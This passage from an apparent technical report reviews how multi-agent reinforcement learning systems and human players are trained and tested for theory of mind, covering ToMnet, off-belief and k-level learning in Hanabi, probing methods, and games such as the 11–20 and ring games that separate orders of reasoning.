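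The saving is smaller than it looks because the shared space holds only first-order beliefs, and Kim leaves the extension to nested beliefs as an open question. The method also compares every pair of beliefs, so in large enough groups its running time will grow with the square of n as well. In a search task with 15 agents, the method succeeded in 80% of runs and the recursive method in 70%, but there were only ten runs of each, and averaging everyone's beliefs also reached 80%. The agents in that task sent their beliefs to their neighbours, so none had to infer a belief from another agent's actions.

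## Training an agent to infer beliefs

The agents described so far use a model of the partner that a designer wrote. A designer who cannot write one can train a neural network to learn it, either from recorded behaviour or by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. But even if the training method allows for second-order beliefs, the network may learn a simpler rule that scores just as well.

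### Learning by watching

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) described an early system that only watched other agents. They trained this network, called ToMnet, to predict how agents would move around small grid mazes. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a few numbers that describe its character. Another part does the same for the current episode so far, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet learns how agents tend to behave by training on many of them, so it needs only a few episodes to adjust to a new one. In one test, most agents went for a favourite object while others took whatever was nearest. After a single episode in which an agent made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object in a new maze from any starting point.

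The false-belief test used agents that could see only a 5×5 window around themselves and had to reach a marked square before collecting their favourite object. When an agent stepped on that square, there was a 10% chance that the objects would instantly swap places. The experimenters forced agents along a fixed path past the favourite object to the marked square, and varied the length of the path so that a swap happened either inside or outside the window. Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old place, while those that could not see it turned back as usual. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap, and predicted both patterns. It did not learn exactly how far the agents could see, and predicted that they would react a little to swaps outside their view.

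A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the core experiments with a related network, ToMnet-N, and attributed its success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief situations. Rabinowitz and colleagues had partly answered this objection by also training a ToMnet that never saw a swap. Its predictions had the same shape, so memorised swaps cannot explain the original result. But a rule such as "agents go back to where their favourite object was when they last passed it" would give the same predictions without representing a belief.

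On either reading, ToMnet reaches the first order at most. The agents it watched were alone in their mazes, so they had no beliefs about anyone else's beliefs for it to infer. Later work used such networks to help choose actions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network does first-order reasoning about goals by estimating a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The designer still has to write a fixed list of possible intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the network learns to assign a probability to each from labels that the game supplies.

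### Learning nested beliefs while playing

In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained agents to form beliefs about beliefs. B0 is an agent's belief about the hidden state of the game, and B1 is its belief about the other player's B0. In this report's count, B1 is therefore first-order and B2 is second-order.

The agent learns B1 from finished games, where it can see what the other player observed. It runs those observations through its own network to find what it would have believed in the other player's place. It then learns to predict that belief from its own observations. The method assumes that the other player draws the same conclusions from her observations as the agent would.

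A belief about a belief is a distribution over distributions, and the agent approximates it with groups of samples. A version of the tiger game shows why single samples are not enough. Player 1 listens at two doors, and half the time the tiger growls and reveals its position. Player 2 stands further off and hears whether there was a growl, but not from which side. She has to guess whether player 1 will now open a door. If she learns from single samples of player 1's belief, the sample is "left" half the time whether or not the tiger growled, so she can't tell the two cases apart. With ten samples, she can. After a growl, player 1 is certain where the tiger is, so all ten samples are "left" half the time. After silence, all ten are "left" only about one time in a thousand (0.5^10). In the experiments, agents solved the game with ten samples and failed badly with one.

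Moreno and colleagues also tested a larger competitive game, Running with Scissors, in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid, each trying to end up with a collection that beats the other's. Agents with B0 or B1 beat agents without belief training. When three B0 agents and three B1 agents trained together, the B1 agents earned more, but this advantage disappeared when they learned from single samples.

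The paper's abstract describes this result as higher-order models outperforming lower-order ones. As this report counts orders, the result compares having first-order beliefs with having no beliefs about other minds. Moreno and colleagues used second-order beliefs only in a three-player tiger game, and left B2 and above in richer games, such as Hanabi, to future work. One obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows as (nK)^l for n players, K samples and order l. With two players and ten samples, each extra order multiplies it by 20.

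An agent can also skip beliefs and learn how others react. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, or PR2, split the probability of a pair of actions in state s into two factors:

P(mine, hers | s) = P(mine | s) × P(hers | s, mine)

Most earlier methods treated the other player's action as independent of the agent's own. In PR2, the agent learns to approximate how the other player would respond to each action it might take, and it uses those predicted responses to improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions).

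Predicting the other player's response matters in a game where one player picks x and earns xy, while the other picks y and earns -xy, with both numbers between -1 and 1. If y is positive, the first player raises x. The second then lowers y below zero, the first lowers x, and simple learners keep repeating this cycle. A player who expects the other to answer x = 1 with y = -1, and x = -1 with y = 1, sees that either choice loses 1 and picks x = 0, the equilibrium choice. Wen and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge in self-play if the game has a single Nash equilibrium, meaning only one pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing their own strategy alone.

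Wen and colleagues call this level-1 recursion and describe it as modelling what opponents believe about the agent's beliefs, which would be second-order belief modelling. But the network learns the probabilities of actions given other actions. "She tends to answer rock with paper" is a more detailed prediction than "she usually plays paper", but neither attributes a belief to her. PR2 therefore shows that anticipating reactions can help learning, but it doesn't establish whether its agents represent any mental state.

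### A public belief for Hanabi

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents BAD, a method for the card game Hanabi that infers the unstated meaning of a partner's actions without nested beliefs. It uses a public belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of hidden cards given only what all the players can see. Every player can compute this belief in the same way and get the same answer.

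A turn has four steps:

1. From the public belief, the program picks a rule that gives the acting player an action for every hand she might be looking at.
2. The acting player applies the rule to the cards she actually sees.
3. Everyone observes her action.
4. Everyone removes from the public belief the hands for which the rule would have given a different action, and rescales the rest.

Suppose the newest card in Bertram's hand has a 0.3 probability of being playable and, under the rule, Agnes hints red if the card is playable and discards otherwise. (This ignores the case where Bertram has no red card, which would make the hint illegal.) A red hint raises the probability to 1, even if the card is blue, and a discard lowers it to 0. A two-player game starts with about 6.2 × 10^13 possible pairs of hands, so the program approximates the update by tracking each card separately and sampling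 thousands of hands.

BAD has no definite order of theory of mind. Foerster and colleagues point out that the public belief makes the recursion of an I-POMDP unnecessary. All the players compute this belief and know that the others do too, so it replaces every order of recursion. This works only if all the players run the same program and share the random numbers it uses to pick rules. A human partner does neither, and BAD does not separately represent what that person believes.

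Playing with a copy of itself, BAD averaged 24.17 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. The best hand-written program that Foerster and colleagues found averaged 23.37. They counted points even in games that ended when the players lost their third life. Scoring those games as zero lowers BAD's average to 23.92.

### How conventions can produce a score of 24

Foerster and colleagues found a convention in BAD's games that was close to the rule in the example. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time. They estimated that about 40% of the players' information about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

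BAD calculates what such a hint implies, but an agent can follow the same convention just by linking "my partner hinted red" to "play the newest card". Training in self-play rewards this link whenever it works, because the partner is a copy of the agent and changes along with it. The explicit calculation seems to add little. In the same experiments, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, received only what the hints and card counts literally implied and had to learn any further meaning through training. It averaged 23.92, compared with 24.17 for BAD under the same scoring.

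Cross-play exposes such conventions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tested 12 agents from separate training runs of the Simplified Action Decoder, a later method. The agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs. The runs had reached different conventions, so an agent's signals misled its new partner. The agents averaged 0.83 with Clone Bot, a network trained to copy people's moves in online games. A self-play score near 24 therefore shows only that two copies share an effective code.

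### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to stop these codes from forming. During training, the agent interprets every past action as if a fixed, known policy π0 had chosen it, whoever really did. It assumes that both players will follow the policy it is now learning, π1, from this point on. The value of a position is then

V(h) = the average of V^π1(g) over full game histories g, drawn from P(g | h, π0)

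where h is what the agent has seen so far. In practice, a separate network learns from games played by π0 to guess the agent's own hand. At each turn the program draws a hand from these guesses, tries the action in a copy of the game with that hand, lets the partner respond, and learns from the result.

At level 1, π0 picks its moves at random, so it hints red equally often whether or not Bertram's newest card is playable. The probability in the earlier example therefore stays at 0.3, playing the card is still a bad bet, and the red hint never takes on its second meaning. Agnes has to tell Bertram enough about the card for him to see that it is playable. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution in turn-based games once π0 and the amount of randomness in the choice of actions are fixed. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy.

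"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates the idea with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, but Bob can decline to guess and earn them 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb for free, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Agents trained in self-play use the bulb and earn 10 points when paired with themselves. But half of the training runs choose "on" for cat and half choose it for dog, so agents from different runs average about 0 when paired together. In off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the bulb because he treats Alice's signal as random. His best option is then to decline, so signalling earns only 0.5 points. Letting him see the pet earns 10 - 5 = 5 points, and agents from every run choose it.

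In Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs. Players can therefore earn almost 21 points without reading anything into a partner's choices. Hu and colleagues trained each higher level by repeating the process with the previous level as π0. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 player, who makes useful moves and shares useful facts. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it.

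Level 2 therefore has the structure of first-order reasoning about what a partner knows and wants. Level 3 is second-order, because the agent interprets its partner as someone who is also interpreting the agent. These orders describe how the training works. The guessing network outputs only cards, and the policy need not represent a belief about a belief.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) provides evidence on what the higher levels learn. For each card played, it calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. It rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Plays made straight after the partner has hinted the card's colour account for about three quarters of the level-5 gap. If the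 hints are taken literally, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do. The higher levels have mostly learned one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card, and following it takes only first-order reasoning.

People in the same study had a gap of 26.2 points, though they came from an online community that teaches its conventions. They stood out in their use of the finesse, a move in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play a different one. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses this move to illustrate the role of higher-order knowledge about strategies. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, the literal failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. Level-5 agents rarely tried it. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that depth of reasoning alone does not explain the difference, and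 suggest that a method that starts from a fixed base policy may be unable to produce such hints.

### K-level training

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained a network for each level of the level-k model, starting from a level 0 that plays at random. Unlike off-belief learning, this method assumes a fixed policy for the partner's future moves as well as for interpreting her past ones. A level-1 agent expects its partner to keep playing at random, so hints seem pointless, and it scores only about 4 points when paired with itself. In the pet game, a level-1 Alice assumes that Bob plays at random, which gives signalling an expected payoff of (0.5 + 10 - 10)/3 = 0.17, so she ends the game for a payoff of 1.

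Earlier attempts at k-level training in Hanabi trained one level at a time and did poorly. Cui and colleagues found the reason by training each level for 24 hours, freezing it, and then starting the next. The resulting level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agents from their own training run, but 17.04 with those from other runs. They had adapted to the quirks of one frozen partner, and with unfamiliar partners they lost all three lives in about 20% of games. Training all the levels at once largely fixed the problem, raising the averages to 23.47 and 23.16. Each level then learned from a partner that kept changing and was fairly random early on, which made the partner's quirks less useful. Cui and colleagues also trained another agent to respond to a mixture of all the levels, with most weight on the top ones.

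The table combines two-player results from Hu et al. and Cui et al. The Other-Play method stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable features, such as the names of the colours.

| Training method | With itself | With other runs of the same method | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
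| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, one level at a time, level 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Response to a mixture of k-levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Cui and colleagues report that their mixture method scored highest with Clone Bot, but they list level-4 off-belief learning at 16.00, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 16.76. The two methods perform about equally on this test.

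A level-5 player corresponds to fourth-order theory of mind under the conversion given earlier. The agents in the two k-level rows are both at level 5, but their cross-play scores differ by five points because of the training schedule alone, so an agent's level does not determine its score. A network at any level only has to learn how the network below it behaves, and it can do that without representing the reasons for that behaviour.

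### Checking what an agent has learned

Researchers can check whether an agent represents its partner's beliefs by training a small extra network, often called a probe, to recover those beliefs from the agent's memory. If the probe works in new games, the information is present, but the agent may not be using it. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave each of their maze agents an extra output that reported where the agent believed the objects were. They point out that these reports did not cause the agents' actions, because the output and the policy read separately from the same memory.

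An agent that is given a belief directly may not use it either. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) calculated what a partner probably believed about her own hand and gave the result to a standard learning agent. This alone did not improve the agent's performance, but it did better when it was also rewarded for hints that moved the partner's estimated belief closer to the truth.

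Moreno and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence that agents use their beliefs when they act. Their control agents had the same belief outputs, but belief training could not alter the memory they used to make decisions, and they earned less reward. To show that a particular belief guides an action, a researcher would have to change that belief inside the network and see whether the action changes to match. The test cases also need partners whose beliefs differ from the agent's, because otherwise the probe may be detecting the agent's own belief.

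A second check is to pair the agent with a new partner. If its score drops sharply, it relied on something specific to its training partners. It may still have had a model of them, because an agent with a detailed but mistaken model also fails. A small drop does not prove that the agent models its partners, since level-1 off-belief agents infer nothing from a partner's choices and their scores barely fall in cross-play. The result also depends on the new partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, found that off-belief agents play poorly with partners trained by other methods and need millions of interactions to adapt.

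A swap also does not show which convention failed. Fukushima and Puphal tested conventions by blocking them one at a time in trained level-5 agents. When neither player could play a card straight after a hint about its colour, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The loss was modest because the players often made the same play a turn later. When they could never play cards known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. Blocking a single use of a convention can therefore understate its importance.

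The most direct test of first-order reasoning changes what the partner has seen while keeping her behaviour the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this by forcing agents along a set path and moving objects in or out of view. If the observer's prediction changes, it must depend on what the partner saw, because her actions were identical. The observer could still be tracking a cue that goes with her belief, such as distance, instead of the belief itself. In Hanabi, an experimenter could compare two positions with the same cards and the same last move, where the partner already knows about her playable card in only one of them. An agent that tracks her knowledge should give the hint when she does not know and save the token when she does, but an agent with a rule against repeating hints would do the same.

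For second-order reasoning, the partner's evidence about the cards or the maze must also stay fixed, and only her evidence about what the agent knows may change, as in the Sally–Anne story with the window. Among the agents above, only those in the three-player tiger game faced a task built around second-order beliefs.

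## Choosing a task that separates first-order from higher-order reasoning

An action reveals the order of reasoning behind it only if other orders would have led to a different action. If a first-order player and a second-order player would both open the left door, an observer cannot tell from that choice which of them made it. Several games that researchers have used to measure depth of reasoning do not meet this requirement.

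Zhang and Sarkar state the requirement formally for the level-k model, using its sequence of actions a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on. A game has level-K distinguishability if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

so that no two levels up to K share an action. If the sequence contains only n different actions, at least two of the first n + 1 levels must share one, so K can be at most n - 1. Because level k corresponds roughly to order k - 1, a game that separates first-order from second-order reasoning needs different actions at levels 2 and 3. Levels 0 and 1 should also differ from both, or a simpler player could pass for a deeper one.

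### Games that confuse the orders

Suppose two players are dividing 10 items. Each claims a number of them, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 10. The best response is to claim whatever the other player leaves. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims 3, and a level-2 player claims 10 - 3 = 7. A player who claims 7 may therefore have reasoned for two steps or not at all. Zhang and Sarkar found this flaw in a negotiation game that other researchers had adapted to test language models. The flaw arises whatever the level-0 player claims, as long as every item is worth something to both players.

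Rock-paper-scissors separates one more level. Because level 3 repeats the level-0 action, K is 2 and a second-order player can look like someone following a fixed rule. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to either move, so players at every level from 1 upwards defect. Grueneisen (2015) describes the same problem in earlier studies of children, which used tasks where zero-order and second-order reasoning led to the same option. The experimenters had to rely on the children's own accounts of their thinking, so they may have underestimated the children.

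A game that separates orders of reasoning in theory may also fail to separate them during play. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had people play the Mod game, with 24 numbers arranged in a circle, against agents of known order. They left out the ToM-0 agent after a pilot study because it behaved just like the ToM-1 agent. Suppose the agent has just played 23 and the person has won with 24. The ToM-0 agent predicts that the person will play 24 again, so it plays 1, the next number on the circle. The ToM-1 agent predicts that the person will expect 23 again and therefore repeat 24, so it also plays 1. The two agents choose differently only after rounds that the person did not win, and people won most of their rounds against these agents.

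A total score in Hanabi or Overcooked is even weaker evidence of a player's order of reasoning. Hanabi players gain points by interpreting hints, but also by counting cards, planning discards and sharing conventions. In Overcooked, a pair can raise its score by planning shorter routes. Experimenters can learn more by comparing how players act in selected game positions that differ only in what the partner knows.

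### False-belief stories and Marble Drop

The window version of the Sally–Anne story separates second-order reasoning from zero- and first-order reasoning, which both lead to the answer "the box". Separating zero-order from first-order reasoning also requires the ordinary version.

A child can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. A child who forgets that Sally looked through the window will think she still believes the marble is in the basket, and may report that belief. The experimenter can detect this mistake with a control question about where Sally will really look, because a child who followed the story will say "the box". With only two hiding places, a guess is right half the time, so the experimenter needs to use several stories.

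Stories test literal theory of mind, or answering questions about beliefs, while games test functional theory of mind, or using them to act well. In *Children’s Application of Theory of Mind in Reasoning and Language*, Flobbe, Verbrugge and colleagues gave the same children a false-belief task, a strategic game and a sentence task to compare the abilities directly.

Marble Drop is a turn-taking game that tests second-order reasoning without a story. A person and a computer control trapdoors that steer a marble towards one of several bins. Each bin shows a reward for each player, and darker colours mean larger rewards. In the version with three trapdoors, the person can drop the marble into bin A or let it roll on. If the person lets it roll on, the computer can drop it into bin B or let it roll to the last trapdoor, where the person chooses between bins C and D.

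Two invented layouts show how the choices separate the orders. The numbers stand for the rewards, with the person's first.

| | Bin A | Bin B | Bin C | Bin D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Layout 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |

In layout 1, a zero-order player sees the 4 in bin C and lets the marble roll. A first-order player also lets it roll, reasoning that the computer wants the 4 in bin D and will presumably keep the marble moving towards it, letting the player take C. A second-order player realises that the computer expects the player to stop at C. The computer would get only 1 there, so it will take 3 from bin B and leave the player with 2. The second-order player therefore stops at bin A and gets 3.

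In layout 2, the zero-order player lets the marble roll, aiming for the 4 in bin B. The first-order player expects the computer to aim for D again, which would leave her with at most 2, so she stops at A. The second-order player realises that the computer will expect her to choose C over D, and will therefore prefer to stop at B, where it gets 3 and she gets 4. She lets the marble roll. Each order produces a different pair of choices across the two layouts, and a player who always stops can't be mistaken for a second-order reasoner.

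The predictions for the first-order player assume that she expects the computer to head for its best remaining bin. A player can also reach the second-order answer without thinking about what the computer believes, by starting at the last trapdoor and working backwards, treating the computer as a rule that picks the larger orange reward. This is a valid way to plan, and an experimenter could check for it with a version in which a fixed mechanism replaces the person's last choice. The calculation would stay the same, but there would be no plan for the computer to anticipate.

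### The 11–20 game

Any level-k analysis depends on what level-0 players do, and in many games researchers have to guess. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game with an obvious level-0 choice. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

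A level-0 player, who ignores the other player, asks for 20. A level-1 player asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17, down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can ask for 10, so the best response to 11 is 20, and the game can distinguish levels only up to 9. First-order reasoning leads to 18 ("she thinks I'll take 20, so she'll ask for 19"), and second-order reasoning leads to 17.

These choices do not require certainty about the other player. Suppose a level-2 player believes that a share p of people will choose 19. Asking for 18 earns 18 + 20p on average. Asking for 19 earns the most if all the rest choose 20, in which case it averages 19 + 20(1 - p). Even then, asking for 18 is better if p is above 52.5%. The same calculation for level 3 gives a threshold of 55%. Undercutting does not reduce the other player's payoff, so kindness gives nobody a reason to avoid it.

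The lower numbers are harder to interpret. When Arad and Rubinstein asked players afterwards to explain their choices, those who had picked 11 to 16 often said they had guessed, so a request for 12 is poor evidence of eight steps of reasoning. A player with a good sense of what people usually do could also choose 17 without any second-order reasoning. In that experiment, 30% of players asked for 18, so a request for 17 earned the most on average, 23 shekels.

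The main confound is that players give up little money by making a high request to try for the bonus. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, tested this by putting the ten amounts in a row of boxes and paying the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. The 20 was always at the right-hand end, and in one arrangement the other boxes ran from 19 on the far left down to 11, next to the 20. A level-1 player should now choose 11, which would pay 11 + 20 = 31, and only a level-9 player should choose 19.

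Many people chose 19 anyway. They were probably not reasoning through nine steps, because 19 gives only one point less than the safe 20 and is the better choice if the chance of the other player choosing the neighbouring box is above 5%. Most participants expected varied choices, and when asked to predict the others, they usually spread their predictions over three to seven boxes. In the standard arrangement, an observer would have counted the same cautious choice as level 1.

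### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that need no assumption about level 0. Four players are arranged in a ring, and each picks a, b or c at the same time. Each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's, with player 4's depending on player 1's. Player 4 has one action that is best for her whatever player 1 does, so the reasoning starts from that action and works back to player 1.

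Each participant plays all four positions in two games that differ only in player 4's payoffs. The predictions below are for the version in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023).

| Position | Choice in game 1 | Choice in game 2 | What the participant has to work out | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | b | c | Her own best action | 0 |
| Player 3 | c | b | That player 4 will take her best action | 1 |
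| Player 2 | c | a | That player 3 expects this of player 4 | 2 |
| Player 1 | b | c | That player 2 expects player 3 to expect it | 3 |

Economists call orders of reasoning "orders of rationality" and count them from 1, so their fourth-order rationality is third-order reasoning in this report. Chen and colleagues rearranged player 4's payoffs in one game because, in Kneeland's original, a standard level-k model predicted the same action for different types.

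Kneeland inferred a participant's order partly from the choices that stayed the same between games. The payoffs of players 2 and 3 are identical in both games, so a participant in player 2's position who does not think as far as player 4 has no reason to change her choice, and Kneeland assumed that she would not. Chen and colleagues dropped this assumption, citing an experiment in which more than three quarters of participants changed their choices between two identical ring games. They credited participants with an order only if their choices matched the predictions for the corresponding position and all the easier ones. A participant who picks at random in one position still has a one in nine chance of matching both predictions there, which would raise her measured order by at least one.

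A participant may be able to reason further than a low result suggests. If she can reason to the third order but believes the others are careless, she has no reason to use third-order reasoning. Chen and colleagues addressed this by pairing participants with computer players. They told participants that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed everyone else did the same, and believed everyone knew this about the computers. A participant who still didn't reason all the way through the game had probably reached her limit or misunderstood the game. For comparison, participants also played against the recorded choices of other people, and reasoned less deeply in those games.

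A player's beliefs about her opponent can also make her reasoning look deeper than it is. Chen and colleagues used a game in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and earn more the closer they come to half of the other's number. No number above 50 is ever the best choice. Players who assume that the other also knows this stay at 25 or below, and each further step of reasoning roughly halves the limit. A player might choose 1 after many such steps, or only because she expects the other to choose 2.

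Some beliefs do not fit the level-k model, such as a player's belief that her opponent can reason further than she can. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, proposed a way to detect such players from their choices. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the structure of the game can also distort the measured order of reasoning enough to invalidate the result, and they used explicit axioms to single out a new class of games, the e-ring games.

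### Ring 11–20

The four-player ring only tests up to third-order reasoning, and in the 11–20 game a player can reach any level by subtraction. Someone who sees that level 1 asks for 19 can calculate the level 7 request as 20 - 7 = 13 without thinking about anyone's beliefs. A further concern with language models is that their training data may include the standard game and discussions of its solution.

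Zhang and Sarkar built Ring 11–20 to deal with both problems. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player earns 10 more for choosing exactly 3 less than her left neighbour, and 3 more for choosing exactly 7 more than her right neighbour. A level-k player assumes that both neighbours are at level k - 1. The best responses from level 0 to level 9 are

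20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and level 10 returns to 20.

At first, the best response at each level is 3 less than at the level before, which wins the larger bonus. This pattern breaks at level 4, where the player expects both neighbours to choose 11. Choosing 8 would pay 8 + 10 = 18, choosing 20 would pay 20 with no bonus, and choosing 18 would pay 18 + 3 = 21, so the best response is 18. A player who keeps subtracting 3 arrives at 8, 5 and 2. None of these numbers is the best response at any level, so they are counted as errors and not mistaken for deep reasoning.

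Other shortcuts remain possible. All ten best responses lie between 11 and 20, and if those ten numbers are arranged in a circle, each response is three places back from the previous one. A player who spots this pattern can calculate the answer for any level directly. But she cannot find the rule from the first two numbers alone and has to work through at least one of the jumps.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games, but in these the answers follow a nearly constant step:

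- **A modified 11–20 game.** Players choose from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for being exactly two below the other, or 8 for being one below. The answers run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- **An all-pay auction.** Both players pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 12. The best response is to bid one more than the other player, from 0 up to 10.
- **A demand game over 20 points.** If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower one still earns 80% of its value and the higher earns nothing. Players undercut by one until they expect a demand of 11. Undercutting would then earn 0.8 × 10 = 8, while accepting the remainder earns 9, so the sequence goes from 11 to 9.

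In one set of trials, the models received a description of their opponents' depth of reasoning, so exactly one answer was correct. This measures whether players can carry out a given number of steps, but not how many they would take unprompted. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the descriptions explained the depth in ordinary sentences, while from level 4 they named the level. A change in performance between levels 3 and 4 could therefore come from the wording or from the extra depth.

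### Estimating an order from noisy choices

People and language models make mistakes and change their minds, so few players match one order in every round. Researchers therefore estimate which type of player best explains a whole series of choices. They first write down what each type would choose in every round, given what has happened so far. They then add a noise parameter, which turns each prediction into a probability for every available action. A common form is the kind of exponential rule that Zoe applied to Ali's choice of bar:

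P(action) ∝ exp(expected score / noise)

Lower noise makes the player's choices more consistent. Zhang and Sarkar used this rule to simulate opponents, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 player should choose 68. With noise of 1, she chooses it about 10% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing among 21 numbers. With noise of 0.1, she chooses it about 96% of the time.

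A type's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the player's actual choices. Suppose two types predict different actions in a round, each with 60% confidence, and the player's choice matches the first prediction. In a game with two actions, the other type assigns that choice a probability of 40%, so the odds shift by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the 24-number Mod game, the other type's remaining 40% is spread evenly over 23 numbers, so the choice has a probability of 0.017 under that type and the odds shift by a factor of about 35. A two-action game would need nearly nine such rounds to provide as much evidence.

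In an earlier study by the same Groningen group, many people playing matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, appeared to follow simple rules based on the last round. Veltman and colleagues suggest that the small number of actions may have made the strategies hard to tell apart, and they chose the Mod game partly for that reason.

If each person plays only once, the researcher can estimate the mix of types in a group but not each person's type. Arad and Rubinstein fitted three models to the choices in the 11–20 game. All three included levels 0 to 3 and a type that chose at random. One also included level 4, and another included levels 4 and 5. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra types improve the fit by more than chance would, did not support adding levels 4 and 5.

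For games with repeated rounds, the Groningen researchers use random-effects Bayesian model selection. Veltman and colleagues considered eight strategies: ToM-0 to ToM-4, and three rules that use only the previous round. One rule moves a fixed distance from the player's own last number, and another moves a fixed distance from the opponent's. The third, win-stay lose-shift, repeats a winning number and usually changes a losing one. For each participant, the researchers calculated how probable the observed choices were under each strategy. All the ToM strategies have the same two adjustable parameters, noise and learning speed, so a deeper strategy does not fit better just by having more parameters.

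The method then estimates what share of the population uses each strategy. The simpler alternative, a fixed-effects analysis, assumes that everyone uses the same strategy, so one unusual person can decide its outcome. Suppose ToM-1 fits each of 15 participants twice as well as win-stay lose-shift, but win-stay lose-shift fits a sixteenth participant 100,000 times better. The first 15 ratios multiply to 2^15, or 32,768, in favour of ToM-1, so the sixteenth participant outweighs them. A random-effects analysis allows strategies to differ between people, and still finds that ToM-1 fits most of the group better.

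Before trusting such estimates, researchers should test the method on simulated players whose order they know. Veltman and colleagues did this with the agents their participants faced. The method classified the ToM-1, ToM-2 and ToM-3 agents correctly, and for an agent that switched order at random, its estimate was spread about evenly over all the strategies. In earlier work, it also recovered the orders of agents that another team had designed independently. But unlike people, the agents in the Mod game made no random errors, so a stricter test would give the simulated players about as much noise as the method finds in people.

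A recovery test cannot detect a strategy that is not on its list, and even different listed strategies can produce the same choices. As long as its first-order predictions come true, a ToM-1 agent that remembers only the last round always plays two above its own previous number, just like a player who always adds 2. The two can be told apart only if the opponent breaks the pattern, because the ToM-1 agent will then lose confidence in its predictions and change its play, while the other player will keep adding 2.

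Researchers also have to decide whether players expect others to make errors. In the usual level-k model, a player makes random errors but assumes that her opponent makes none. Goeree and colleagues compared this with a model in which players allow for each other's errors. They fitted both models to the standard 11–20 game and used them to predict choices in the rearranged versions. The model with expected errors predicted much better than the level-k model, and it could explain why people chose 19 in cases where the level-k model required nine steps of reasoning. A good fit to one game is therefore weak evidence that an estimated level is right.

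### Why few of these tasks are cooperative

In a game where two partners only need to match, the best response to "left" is "left", so every level repeats the level-0 action and K is 0. In a competitive game, the levels produce different actions because each player has a reason to avoid doing what the other expects. A cooperative task has to separate the orders another way, usually by giving the partners different information. In the Canteen Dilemma of Bolander and colleagues, for example, the players' arrival times determine the depth of their shared knowledge.

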